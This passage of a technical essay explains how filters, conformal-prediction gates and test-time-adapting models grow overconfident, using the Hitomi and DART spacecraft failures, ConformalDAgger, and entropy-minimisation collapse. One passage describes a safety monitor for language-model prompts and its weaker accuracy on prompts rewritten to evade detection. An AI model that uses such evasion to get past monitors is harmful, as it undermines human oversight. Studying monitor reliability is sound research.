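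At that rate, the orientation error reaches the gate's limit of 1 degree in less than three minutes. The star tracker was not working steadily again until about four minutes after the restart, so the software rejected its correct readings. The software then set the satellite rotating to cancel a rotation that did not exist. Hours later, wrong thruster settings made the spin much faster, and both solar panels probably broke off.

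JAXA used this gate because the star tracker was sometimes noisy, the gyroscopes were fairly accurate without it, and ground controllers were supposed to deal with anything unusual. But the trouble began while the satellite was out of contact. Telemetry showed an abnormal orientation almost five hours before the breakup, and controllers did not manage to correct it.

Hitomi's filter had restarted only minutes earlier, so long use had not made it overconfident. But the limit of 1 degree stayed the same no matter how uncertain the estimate was. A limit based on P would have been wider just after a restart, and the filter might then have accepted the star tracker's readings again. The satellite had sun sensors that could have settled the disagreement, but its software did not use them to determine orientation in normal operation.

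### Why a filter's confidence outruns its accuracy

A filter diverges when its actual error is far larger than its variance implies. Schlee, Standish and Toda described the problem in 1967 for a spacecraft navigating in low Earth orbit. *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter* (Price, 1968) shows how mistakes in a filter's model affect its actual errors. *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) demonstrates both "true" divergence, in which the error grows without limit, and "apparent" divergence, in which it levels off well above what the variance implies.

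A running average diverges in the true sense if the drone is slowly climbing while the filter assumes a constant height. Suppose the drone rises 1 centimeter between readings. After 1,000 readings, the estimate is about 5 meters too low, although the filter's calculated typical error is only 3 centimeters. The estimate falls further behind with every reading.

The fault here is a wrong model. In a linear problem, where the readings and the motion depend on the tracked quantities in a straight-line way, a filter diverges only because of a mistake in the model or the assumed noise, or because of rounding errors. Most navigation problems are not linear. The extended Kalman filter, the version most spacecraft use, replaces the curves with straight lines drawn at the current estimate, which works badly if the estimate is far off.

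*Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), warns that when very precise measurements meet a large initial error, the filter's variance can shrink faster than its error. The filter then "begins to ignore new measurements" even when they are far from the estimate. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (Jiang, Shi and Moura, 2024) proves that the standard update tends to understate uncertainty when measurements are nonlinear, even if the filter's approximations are right on average. A better sensor can make the estimate worse, because the filter's stated uncertainty falls much faster than its error, leaving later readings too little weight to correct it.

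Raanes, Bocquet and Carrassi (2019) explain in *Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures* that, in chaotic systems such as the weather, a variance that is already too small also tends to grow too little between observations, so the filter gives the next observations too little weight as well.

A filter can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence many times. Many sensors smooth their own output, so consecutive readings share an error. If 100 readings share a single error and the filter treats them as independent, its variance is 100 times too small. For this reason, Carpenter and D'Souza warn in their handbook against feeding one filter's output into another. Models that train on their own confident outputs can become overconfident in a similar way.

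### How DART hit the satellite it was approaching

On 15 April 2005 NASA launched DART, a spacecraft that was supposed to approach another satellite and manoeuvre around it without human help. Less than 11 hours later it ran into the satellite. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* attributes the failure to a combination of faults, including a gain that gave the software's own estimate too much weight.

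DART compared its estimated position with measurements from its sensors. If the two differed too much, the software reset, discarding the estimate and starting again from the main GPS receiver. But that receiver's velocity was wrong by about 0.6 meters per second, so each reset put the same error back into the estimate. The gain was too low for later measurements to correct the error, so the estimate drifted away again until the next reset. These resets happened about once every three minutes throughout the mission.

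A simplified example with assumed figures shows how the gain could make this difference. Suppose the software resets when the two positions differ by 80 meters, and ignore direct corrections to the position. If each second's measurements remove a thirtieth of the remaining velocity error, the position error levels off at 18 meters and no further reset occurs. If they remove only a three-hundredth, the position error grows towards 180 meters, passing 80 after about three minutes and triggering a reset that brings back the full velocity error.

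The constant corrections wasted fuel. The inaccurate navigation also made DART miss the point where it would have begun measuring its distance to the satellite directly. The software recognised this point only if DART came within 6.3 meters of it, a limit that the investigators judged too small, and DART missed that limit by less than 2 meters. DART could still steer towards the satellite but had no accurate measurement of its distance. It hit the satellite at 1.5 meters per second, while its software estimated that it was 130 meters away and retreating at 0.3 meters per second. The collision-avoidance system relied on the same navigation data, so it could not provide an independent check.

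Engineers had lowered the gain late in development, after correcting a units error in a simulation, to improve simulated performance close to the target. Because of schedule pressure, they never tested the change properly. The investigators later showed that the original, higher gain would have ended the cycle of resets. The velocity error was a known bug whose fix nobody had implemented, and the preflight simulations assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly. Most of the team did not know that the software used this measurement.

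The head of the investigation told SpaceNews that the receiver's error would not have mattered if the designers had allowed for it. Each reset cleared the overconfident estimate but restarted from bad data, so it didn't help. Resetting any other agent has the same problem if the saved state contains the original mistake.

Carpenter and D'Souza's handbook states that nobody has ever attributed a NASA mission failure to an extended Kalman filter. DART is not clearly a counterexample, because the public overview does not name the type of filter and NASA withheld the full report under export controls. The investigators also blamed the gain setting and the data rather than the method, though a badly chosen gain in a sound method helped ruin the $110 million mission.

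### What it costs to keep a filter responsive

The most direct remedy is to assume that the tracked quantity changes a little between readings. The filter adds a constant Q, called process noise, to P before each reading, so P never falls to zero. With R = 1 and Q = 0.01, the gain settles at just under 0.1, and the filter closes half of any gap in about seven readings, however long it has been running. This also makes the estimate noisier. If the height is constant, the typical error after 1,000 readings is 0.22, compared with 0.03 for the running average.

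Process noise also lets a closed gate reopen. After a jump of 10, a three-standard-deviation gate with P near zero would reject essentially every correct reading forever. With Q = 0.01, P grows during the rejections and widens the gate, so the filter typically accepts a correct reading after about 550 readings. That delay may be acceptable for a drone that takes 100 readings a second, where it lasts about 5.5 seconds, but not for one that takes one a minute, where it lasts about nine hours.

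Fitzgerald found that more process noise does not always cure divergence. Olson, Russell and Carpenter (2017) note in *Precomputing Process Noise Covariance for Onboard Sequential Filters* that a fixed amount can also fail if the size of the unmodelled forces changes a lot over time. An amount that suits a coasting spacecraft may be far too small when its thrusters fire.

Covariance inflation multiplies the covariance P by a factor slightly above 1 instead of adding to it. Raanes and colleagues study it in weather-type models, where it makes up for errors that are hard to describe individually. They advise using any specific knowledge of those errors first. The best factor depends on the application and can take a lot of work to find, so some methods estimate it while the filter runs. The Space Shuttle used a related technique called underweighting, which reduces the gain when the estimate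 is very uncertain. This loses some early accuracy but keeps P from shrinking too fast, so later readings still affect the estimate.

Another option is to discount old data. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, each reading counts 5% less every time a new one arrives, so the estimate is in effect an average of about the last 20 readings. When the filter estimates a single number, this is the same as inflating P by about 5% before each reading, and the gain settles at 0.05.

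Forgetting can cause the opposite failure when new data are uninformative. Suppose the drone's height sensor is blocked for 200 steps while the software keeps discounting old data. P rises from 0.05 to about 1,400, whereas process noise of 0.01 would have added only 2. The gate then accepts any reading within about 113 meters of the estimate, so the next reading can be badly wrong and still replace the estimate almost entirely.

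*SIFt-RLS* (2024) calls this covariance windup. It can happen even while data keep arriving, if the data carry no information about some of the quantities being estimated. Data from a hovering drone carry information about its weight but not about its air resistance in fast flight, yet ordinary forgetting discounts old information about both. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) notes that forgetting works well if the data keep providing information about every quantity, a condition called persistent excitation. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) handles cases where this condition fails by discounting old information only where new data replace it.

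Windup would have a different effect on an agent that must be confident before it acts. Growing uncertainty makes a navigation filter accept more sensor readings, but it would leave this agent with fewer permitted actions. Discounting old measurements could therefore push SafeOpt's robot back towards its starting settings.

For sensor biases, Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a compromise called a Gauss-Markov model, in which the bias wanders but tends to return towards zero. Without new data, uncertainty about the bias grows, but only up to a limit. They also recommend that operators be able to force the filter to accept a type of measurement that its gate would reject, and to raise P again without changing the estimate. The filter can restart from a separate backup trajectory that no measurements have altered. DART's operators could see hours before the collision that something was wrong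 with its navigation, but the spacecraft could not receive commands.

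## A robot that adjusts its own threshold for asking for help

The gate on the Hitomi satellite had a fixed limit, but a gate can also adjust itself, becoming more cautious after each mistake and less cautious after each success. A simple rule of this kind keeps the long-run error rate at a chosen level, even if conditions change unexpectedly. But the rule needs feedback on whether the agent was right, and for robots that feedback is often late, rare or missing.

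### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Suppose a designer uses conformal prediction with a robot that imitates a person's movements, and wants the robot's set of candidate movements to include the right one 90% of the time. The designer collects 99 fresh cases, measures how far the robot's predicted movement was from the person's in each, and sorts the distances. For a new case, the set includes every movement no further from the prediction than the 90th smallest distance. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is one of the 90 smallest and the set includes the right movement.

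Conformal prediction works with any model, because a poor one gets wider prediction sets. The robot can act when the set is narrow and ask for help when it is wide. But the guarantee that the set will contain the right answer at a chosen rate fails once new cases stop resembling the ones used for calibration.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by adjusting the target as outcomes arrive. Let α be the miss rate the designer wants and α(t) the rate the method aims for at step t. If err is 1 when the set misses the right answer and 0 otherwise, the rule is

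α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045, which widens the next set, and each success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes therefore balance one miss, as the designer intended.

The guarantee comes from adding up these changes, and it requires no assumptions about the data. Over T steps, α(t) changes by γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. It can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set includes everything, so there are no misses and α(t) rises again. Above 1, the set is empty, so every step is a miss and α(t) falls. If α(t) starts at 0.1, the number of misses therefore stays within 19 of a tenth of the steps, or between 81 and 119 in the first 1,000 steps.

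Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on 12 stocks, predicting how much each price would swing from day to day. With a fixed target, the sets failed badly on some of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule stayed near 90% on all 12, averaged over two-year windows. That is a long record for this subject, but stock outcomes are also known every day, whatever the forecaster predicted, and few agents get feedback that good.

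### What a correct average can hide

The guarantee covers the average error rate over the whole deployment, not the rate at a given moment. A robot whose set includes everything on nine steps out of ten and nothing on the tenth would miss exactly 10% of the time without using any information about its task. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, acknowledge the criticism that their first rule might achieve the correct average by alternating between sets that are too wide and too narrow. Their newer method runs several step sizes in parallel and favors those that have done best recently. This controls errors over shorter stretches, but it requires the right answer to be available at every step.

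The average miss rate can also hide a type of case on which the robot misses far more often. If it misses 5% of the time on nine tenths of its cases and 55% of the time on the rest, its overall miss rate is still 10%.

The 10% miss rate is also a problem for a gate because it counts every step, including those on which the robot asks. If the robot asks on 60% of steps, with sets so wide that they never miss, all the misses fall on the 40% of steps where it acts, and its sets miss on 25% of those.

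### Three misses in a row

Starting from 0.1, three misses in a row lower α(t) to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035. The set now includes every possible action, so a robot that acts only on narrow sets has to ask every time. If each set missed exactly as often as intended, the chance of three misses in a row would be 0.1 × 0.055 × 0.01, or about 1 in 18,000. Such a run therefore usually means that something has changed, rather than bad luck, and asking is a sensible response at first.

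The robot takes longer to leave the state in which its set includes every option than to enter it. After seven successes α(t) is exactly zero, so the set still includes everything, and the eighth success raises α(t) to 0.005. The sets are still very wide at that point, and α(t) needs 27 successes in total to return to 0.1. While the set includes everything, any answer from a person counts as a success, so any eight answers are enough to leave this state. If nobody answers, α(t) doesn't change and the robot stalls, much like a Waymo car waiting at a dark traffic light.

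An engineer could count these steps as successes automatically, since a set that includes every option always contains the correct one. The gate would then start to reopen after eight steps even if nobody answered, but without any evidence that the original problem had gone away.

### When silence counts as success

A second version of the rule adjusts the threshold directly. If r(t) is the largest distance from the prediction that the set allows, then

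r(t+1) = r(t) + γ(err − α).

With the same numbers, a miss loosens the threshold by 0.045 and a success tightens it by 0.005. A few misses no longer make the set suddenly include everything, so this version is more practical for robots.

This method is vulnerable to a simple recording error, in which the software counts a success whenever nobody complains. During a silent stretch, the threshold then tightens by 0.005 at every step, whatever the true error rate. After 200 steps it has tightened by 1.0, which is the whole range if distances run from 0 to 1. The robot looks more certain with every step, so it stops asking and no longer gets the answers that could widen the threshold again. This is threshold drift, unlike the stall caused by the three misses.

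A programmer could easily introduce this error by letting a missing outcome default to zero. The software should leave the threshold unchanged when it gets no feedback, but then the threshold adapts only as fast as feedback arrives.

### ConformalDAgger and the expert who changed the task

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) uses the threshold version to decide when a robot should ask for help. Its method, ConformalDAgger, extends a training procedure called DAgger. In DAgger, a robot attempts a task, an expert supplies the right action for situations the robot gets into, and engineers retrain the robot on the enlarged data.

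At each step, the robot predicts its next movement and puts an interval around the prediction. If the expert demonstrates the right movement, the interval narrows if it included that movement and widens if it didn't. If the expert does nothing, the interval stays the same. The robot asks for help when the interval is larger than a fixed limit. A widening interval reaches that limit sooner, which has the same effect as requiring more confidence before acting.

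To make up for missing feedback, the method divides each adjustment by the chance of receiving feedback at that step. If the expert intervenes 20% of the time, each unprompted correction counts five times as much as it would with constant feedback. The step size also grows with the largest recent error, so the interval can widen quickly when the robot's predictions suddenly get worse.

In the simulated task, the robot moved a cup to a goal the expert preferred. It started with 10 demonstrations, then went through 15 episodes, with retraining after each. Each episode had two attempts of at most 100 steps. The simulated expert gave unprompted feedback on 20% of steps and always answered when the robot asked. In one condition the expert switched to a different goal in episode 5, and in another the goal moved in three stages, in episodes 5, 8 and 11.

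Zhao and colleagues compared ConformalDAgger with three earlier methods. SafeDAgger asks for help when a classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the expert's. LazyDAgger asks under the same condition but returns control to the robot only once the difference is much smaller, so the expert stays in control for longer. EnsembleDAgger uses a similar classifier and also trains several copies of the robot's policy, treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

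When the goal switched, the share of steps in which the expert intervened rose from about 20% to about 60% in the same episode under ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% under EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action at most 40% of the time, and 20% of the time by the end. EnsembleDAgger's intervals missed it every time at the switch and still missed it 40% of the time later. The robot also asked for help less often under SafeDAgger than under ConformalDAgger, and more often under LazyDAgger. After retraining, the robot matched the expert's new behavior more quickly with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger.

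EnsembleDAgger can miss a change in the expert's goal because its copies learned from the same demonstrations and can all keep predicting actions that suit the old goal. The robot can detect the change only by comparing those predictions with what the expert does now.

ConformalDAgger's advantage was smaller when the expert's goal moved gradually. It asked for help about as often as EnsembleDAgger at the first and last stages and more often at the middle one. When the expert did not change, every method stayed near the 20% rate of unprompted feedback, with LazyDAgger slightly above it. The methods also did about equally well when the researchers changed the robot's starting position instead of the expert's goal.

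The team then tried ConformalDAgger on a real robot arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard with a sponge. A person used a virtual-reality controller to give 50 demonstrations of wiping in a straight line. The robot then did the task 25 times before retraining. When the person kept wiping in a straight line, the robot's uncertainty stayed below its limit. When the person switched to a zigzag, the robot's requests for help added up to about 35 steps of human control. Robots using EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger asked for help only slightly more than with the straight line. The LazyDAgger robot asked in a similar pattern to the ConformalDAgger robot, but not reliably in every run, so it collected less data about the new movement. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger robot made a clearer zigzag than those trained with EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger.

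These are good results, but they depend heavily on feedback the robot didn't request. Without it, a confident robot would have kept wiping in a straight line without learning that the person now wanted a zigzag. With feedback on 20% of steps, the first correction arrives after about five steps on average. At 1%, it would take about 100 steps, the length of a whole attempt in the simulation. On the real robot, the interface prompted the person at random 20% of the time, so these corrections were audits. An operator could do the same, though few would pay someone to check a fifth of a robot's steps for years.

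Someone also has to choose the fixed limit. The team used 0.06 in the simulation. At 0.03, the robot asked for help on 70–80% of steps in the first episode, before anything had changed. ConformalDAgger adapted well with limits from 0.03 to 0.15, but at 0.09 EnsembleDAgger already failed to detect the switch. With limits of 0.18 and above, ConformalDAgger could also fail to flag high uncertainty, and then it had to rely on unprompted feedback.

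The long-run guarantee adds little in such short runs. If distances range from 0 to 1, the step size is a constant 0.05 and feedback arrives on 20% of steps, the paper's bound allows the miss rate to be up to 25 percentage points off target after 100 steps and up to 2.5 points off after 1,000. But ConformalDAgger resets its intervals at the start of each episode, so misses are never averaged over a long run. Retraining carries the new behavior from one episode to the next.

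### Missing and late feedback

Dividing by the chance of feedback keeps the average adjustment right but makes each adjustment larger. In the first worked example, one unprompted correction at a 20% feedback rate would take α(t) from 0.1 to −0.125. The robot then asks every time, and because it always gets an answer, its adjustments are no longer scaled up. It needs 26 answers to bring α(t) back above zero. Zhao and colleagues saw a related effect in a test on Amazon's stock price, where their method received only a tenth of the outcomes. With a large step size, the scaled version had about the same coverage as an unscaled one but much wider intervals, which for a robot mean more questions.

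Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, add a way to use prior knowledge while keeping the long-run guarantee. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) states that the basic method requires the arrival of an outcome at one step to be independent of arrivals at other steps, which isn't the case when the outcomes come from a reviewer who goes home at night.

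The chance of feedback must also not depend on whether the robot was right. Suppose people report 50% of failures but only 5% of successes. The rule settles where 10% of the reports are failures, but the true error rate there is only 1.1%, so the robot is far too cautious. If people instead report 5% of failures and 50% of successes, 10% of the reports are still failures, but the true error rate is 53%. Voluntary user ratings are likely to be biased in one direction or the other. An operator can avoid this bias by having software choose steps at random and making sure that someone answers every request for feedback on them.

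Late feedback causes a different problem. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a fixed delay splits the adaptive rule into several separate ones. If outcomes arrive five steps late, step 6 adjusts α(t) using the outcome of step 1, step 7 uses that of step 2, and so on. This produces five interleaved sequences of α(t), each adjusted only for its own errors.

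After a sudden change that makes every ordinary set miss, the original rule would miss three times before its set included everything. With the five-step delay, it would miss 15 times. The long-run guarantee still holds but is weaker, because each of the five copies of the rule can be up to 19 misses away from its target, for a total of up to 95.

A correction that arrives after a week can help if conditions last for months, but not if they change daily. El Halabi and Brandt measure this by dividing the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. In simulations, this ratio explained performance well when an error at one step made a similar error likely at the next. It explained performance less well when only the size of errors persisted, or when the process jumped between regimes.

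The analysis assumes that every outcome arrives after the same delay. This can be true for a system that forecasts electricity demand a day ahead, but it usually isn't for an agent that sends emails, because a mistake may be discovered an hour later, a year later or never.

### Wrong reports

*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) studies what happens when some reports are false. Even purely random errors make the threshold too large, because successes are much more common than misses, so most wrong reports record a success as a miss. Suppose the target miss rate is 10% and each report has a 5% chance of being wrong. The threshold settles where 10% of reports are misses, which happens at a true miss rate of 5.6%. If 10% of reports are wrong, only a set that never misses meets the target. Above 10%, the threshold keeps growing.

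On a task with 100 image categories, the sets under the ordinary rule grew until they included nearly every category. A robot with sets that large would ask for help almost all the time. Random errors in the reports therefore push the robot towards a stall, while recording silence as success makes it ask too rarely.

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a filter that ignores reports when the threshold makes the set so wide that it must contain the right answer, or so narrow that it cannot, since the true outcome is then obvious. The second adds test steps to measure how often the reports are wrong. With 50 test steps and a 10% target, it uses 45 sets that include every answer and five that are empty, and counts the false reports. It then corrects later reports for the measured error rate. In the image experiment, this second method kept coverage close to 90%.

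Neither remedy would fix the robot that counts silence as success. With the filter, the threshold falls to the bottom of its range, jumps by 0.045 when the filter detects a miss that is certain, and falls again over the next steps. One in ten recorded outcomes is then a miss, as intended, even though almost every set is too narrow. The second method assumes that misses and successes are equally likely to be misreported. Here, all the false reports come from the five empty sets, so the method would estimate an error rate of about 11% and correct in the wrong direction. The threshold would tighten by about 0.012 a step instead of 0.005 until the filter stopped it.

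Testing the reports is still a good idea. An operator could occasionally give reviewers cases with known answers and count missed errors and false alarms separately. This works if reviewers treat test cases like real ones and their error rates change slowly. Wang and colleagues also tested errors that come in long stretches, such as those from a stuck sensor. Frequent checks kept coverage near the target there too, but coverage drifted when the checks were too far apart.

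### Feedback that depends on what the agent did

Often the agent's own choice determines what it learns. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, consider an agent that sees the right answer only if it was in the set of answers the agent proposed. For example, an assistant might offer a user three files, and the user either picks one or says that none is right. If the user rejects all three, the assistant still learns that any narrower set would have missed too. Their method uses such inferences to score many thresholds at once, and its long-run miss rate approaches the target even if an opponent chooses each case in response to the agent's earlier behavior. The main condition is that the agent always learns whether its set contained the right answer, which is possible for an assistant that shows people a list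 but not for an agent that silently acts on its first choice.

In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) control the error rate among the answers an agent gives, which is a more useful figure for a gate. Their agent gets feedback only when it answers, as a thumbs up or down. If it answers with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed that answer, so the feedback applies to all of them.

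The guarantee weakens as the agent abstains more, and it disappears if the share of abstentions approaches 100%. It is loose even in ordinary use. Suppose the agent has 1,000 candidate thresholds and answers half of 30,000 questions. With a 10% target, the paper's bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 24% of the agent's answers are wrong.

In practice the method did much better. In simulated conversations where GPT-5.4 answered questions about short texts, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, against a target of 10%. Without abstention it was about 19%. In another test, Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of questions, again with a 10% target. The error rate was 5–7% on the easier set and 16–21% on the harder one. The overall rate was below the target when most questions were easy, but it reached 13.8% for GPT-5.4 when 80% were hard. An operator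 who saw only the average error rate for a mostly easy stream would not notice how often the agent was wrong on hard questions.

These figures also depend on who gives the verdicts. In the tests with the two question sets, a smaller language model judged the answers, and its verdicts differed from people's on about 8% of a sample from the harder set. That is nearly as large as the error rate the method was meant to enforce. A deployed agent would face a more basic problem, because the method needs a verdict on every answer and most users never leave one.

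### Asking at random

In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) present OCPQ, a method that uses no feedback on the agent's own predictions. At each step, OCPQ either makes a prediction or asks for the right answer instead. It decides at random when to ask, regardless of the case or the prediction. Each right answer shows which thresholds would have included it, so each request scores every threshold, including those the method has never used.

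Over T steps, OCPQ asks for help about 1/T^(1/3) of the time. In a million steps, that is about 1%, or 10,000 requests. With 32 candidate thresholds, and counting each request as a miss, the expected share of steps with a correct prediction set is at most 4.7 percentage points below the chosen level.

Skalse and colleagues tested this on a monitor that sorts prompts for a language model into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The underlying classifier was right on 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of those rewritten to evade detection. OCPQ was given the right category for about 5% of prompts. At the same coverage, its prediction sets were slightly larger than those of Gibbs and Candès's adaptive rule, which was given the right category for every prompt.

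This is the easiest of these feedback arrangements to deploy, because the operator decides when to ask and needs no ratings from users. The person who answers still has to be right, and the proof also assumes that the agent's behavior does not affect which cases come next. That assumption is reasonable for a monitor that works through a fixed archive, but not for an agent that edits files and then has to work with the results, or for one whose users rephrase a request after a refusal.

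Like the medical agent that kept following an old protocol, OCPQ can respond very slowly to change. Suppose it has a coverage level of 0.9 and only two thresholds, a narrow one that allows a single answer and a wide one that allows everything. For the first 500,000 steps of a million, the single answer is always right, and after that it is always wrong. OCPQ gives a threshold 1 point for a correct single answer, 0.9 for a set that includes everything and 0 for a miss. By the time of the change, the narrow threshold is 50,000 points ahead, and the wide one takes about 55,000 steps to catch up. OCPQ misses on nearly all of those steps but still ends the million with coverage above 90%. Here too, an operator who checked the random answers directly would notice the change after about 100 steps.

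## Vision models and web agents that train on their own confidence

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model keeps changing its own weights as new inputs arrive, training itself to make more confident predictions. It does this without any correct answers to learn from, which a robot that adjusts its own threshold needs at least occasionally. Test-time adaptation can help a lot for a while, such as when fog or a dirty lens makes a camera's images unlike those in the training data. Over a long run, it can leave the model wrong about nearly everything, with confidence scores close to 100%.

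The usual training signal is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If the model gives category i probability pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when every category is equally likely. After each batch of inputs, entropy minimisation changes the model's weights slightly to lower the entropy of its predictions on those inputs.

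### Each update strengthens the current answer

With two categories, the model produces a single number z, called a logit, and the probability of the first category is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the entropy with respect to z is

−z · p(1 − p).

Training lowers the entropy by moving z against this slope, always away from zero. If p is 0.9, z is about 2.2 and the slope is about −0.2. A step size of 1 then moves z to about 2.4 and p to 0.916. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so a wrong prediction gets the same push as a right one made with the same confidence. The push is strongest at a confidence of about 82% and fades as confidence approaches 100%, so an extremely confident model hardly changes.

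*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to expect training on a model's own confidence to work: confident predictions are more often right, and predictions on corrupted images have higher entropy. All predictions also depend on the same weights, so a change that raises confidence on images the model gets right may correct its answers to harder ones.

The shared weights also make a much worse solution possible. Suppose a classifier is right about every image, giving 60% of them a logit of 1.5 and the other 40% a logit of −1.5, so its confidence is always 82%. Suppose also that training can change only one number, which is added to every logit. Each image in the larger group pushes that number up as hard as each image in the smaller group pushes it down, so it rises because the larger group has more images. This eventually moves the smaller group's logits past zero,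 which changes the classifier's answers for those images. By the time the number reaches 5, every image gets the same answer with an average confidence of 99%, and accuracy has fallen from 100% to 60%. A gate with a threshold of 0.95 would now accept all of these answers, though it would have accepted none at the start.

In an example from *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024), minimising entropy leads to a classifier that gives every input the same answer, even though the two categories are equally common, the initial classifier is the best possible one and the data do not change.

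### Short tests and long streams

Tent is the method that made entropy minimisation popular. It changes only the parameters that scale and shift signals inside the network, which make up less than 1% of the total. Wang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and snow. Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a simpler method that only recomputes the network's internal averages for each batch.

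In another of their tests, Tent raised the error rate of a model trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% on photographs of house numbers. Most of the model's answers were wrong to begin with, so Tent mostly strengthened wrong answers.

The ImageNet-C test was also short, because the model restarted from its original weights for each corruption. For *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images, at three levels of difficulty, in which one corruption gradually turns into another. They compared the results with those from an existing stream a tenth as long. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for one type of network. Guessing would score 0.1%.

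| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million, easy | 7.5 million, medium | 7.5 million, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed averages only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA (learns only from confident predictions) | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA (ETA plus a penalty for changing the weights) | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
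| RDumb (ETA plus regular resets) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Researchers call a model collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. Tent collapsed on every stream. ETA came second on the shorter stream, but its accuracy was close to chance on the medium and hard long ones. Recomputing the averages helped on every stream and never caused a collapse. That method also adapts the model to new images, but it doesn't train the model on its own predictions.

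Collapse can be sudden. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) reports a test of pseudo-labelling, a related method in which the model treats its own predictions as correct labels. The model went through 15 corruptions in a row. It made fewer errors than the unadapted model on each of the first nine, so a test that ended there would have favoured the method. But its error rate rose from 46% on the ninth corruption to 94% on the tenth, then stayed above 98% for the remaining five, including a change in brightness on which the unadapted model was wrong only 26% of the time.

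### Learning only from confident predictions

ETA doesn't train on uncertain predictions or those that resemble its earlier ones. The uncertainty filter works like the gates that discard sensor readings in navigation software. It excludes only very uncertain predictions, because its entropy limit is 0.4 × ln 1,000, or about 2.8, which is the entropy of an even choice among 16 categories. Training also lowers the entropy of predictions, so more of them pass the filter over time, including wrong ones.

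EATA's penalty keeps the important weights close to their original values, which protected it in the tests by Press and colleagues until they changed the setup. With a limit of 0.7 × ln 1,000, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance on all three levels of difficulty. With a vision transformer, a different type of network, it scored 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran EATA on the hard streams with the original type of network in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* and got 0.8%, compared with 8.7% for Press and colleagues. A method this sensitive to its settings would need close supervision in a long deployment.

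Other methods use two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions. After each update, each of the teacher's weights typically becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the student's. The original weights make up 0.999^n of the teacher after n updates, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher's weights come almost entirely from the student, which has learned from the teacher's predictions, including the wrong ones.

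*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such a teacher helps. On one pass through the ImageNet-C corruptions, a student with a slowly changing teacher reached 27.3% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model, but its average over 20 passes was only 7.9%. With a teacher that never changed, the student reached 28.8% on one pass and averaged 31.3% over 20. A teacher that followed its student ten times more slowly than the first did better than the fixed teacher over 20 passes but much worse over 100. A test is therefore weak evidence about a deployment that lasts several times longer.

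### What a reset saves and what it throws away

RDumb restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images, which means about 117 resets in a stream of 7.5 million. This loses little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. In tests on separate corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Press and colleagues tried several reset intervals and measured accuracy of 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Within this range, resetting too often lowered accuracy more than resetting too rarely.

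A fixed schedule resets the model regardless of how well it is doing. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy on the hard streams over the ten batches before and after each reset. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and the rest lowered it, by an average of 11.6 points. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy, about a fifth of the time until the next reset.

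These figures mean that a reset lowered accuracy by an average of about 2 points over the next ten batches. Yet the same method averaged 9.8% accuracy on the hard streams with resets and 0.3% without them. An operator who judged resets by their immediate effect would stop resetting the model, and it would collapse.

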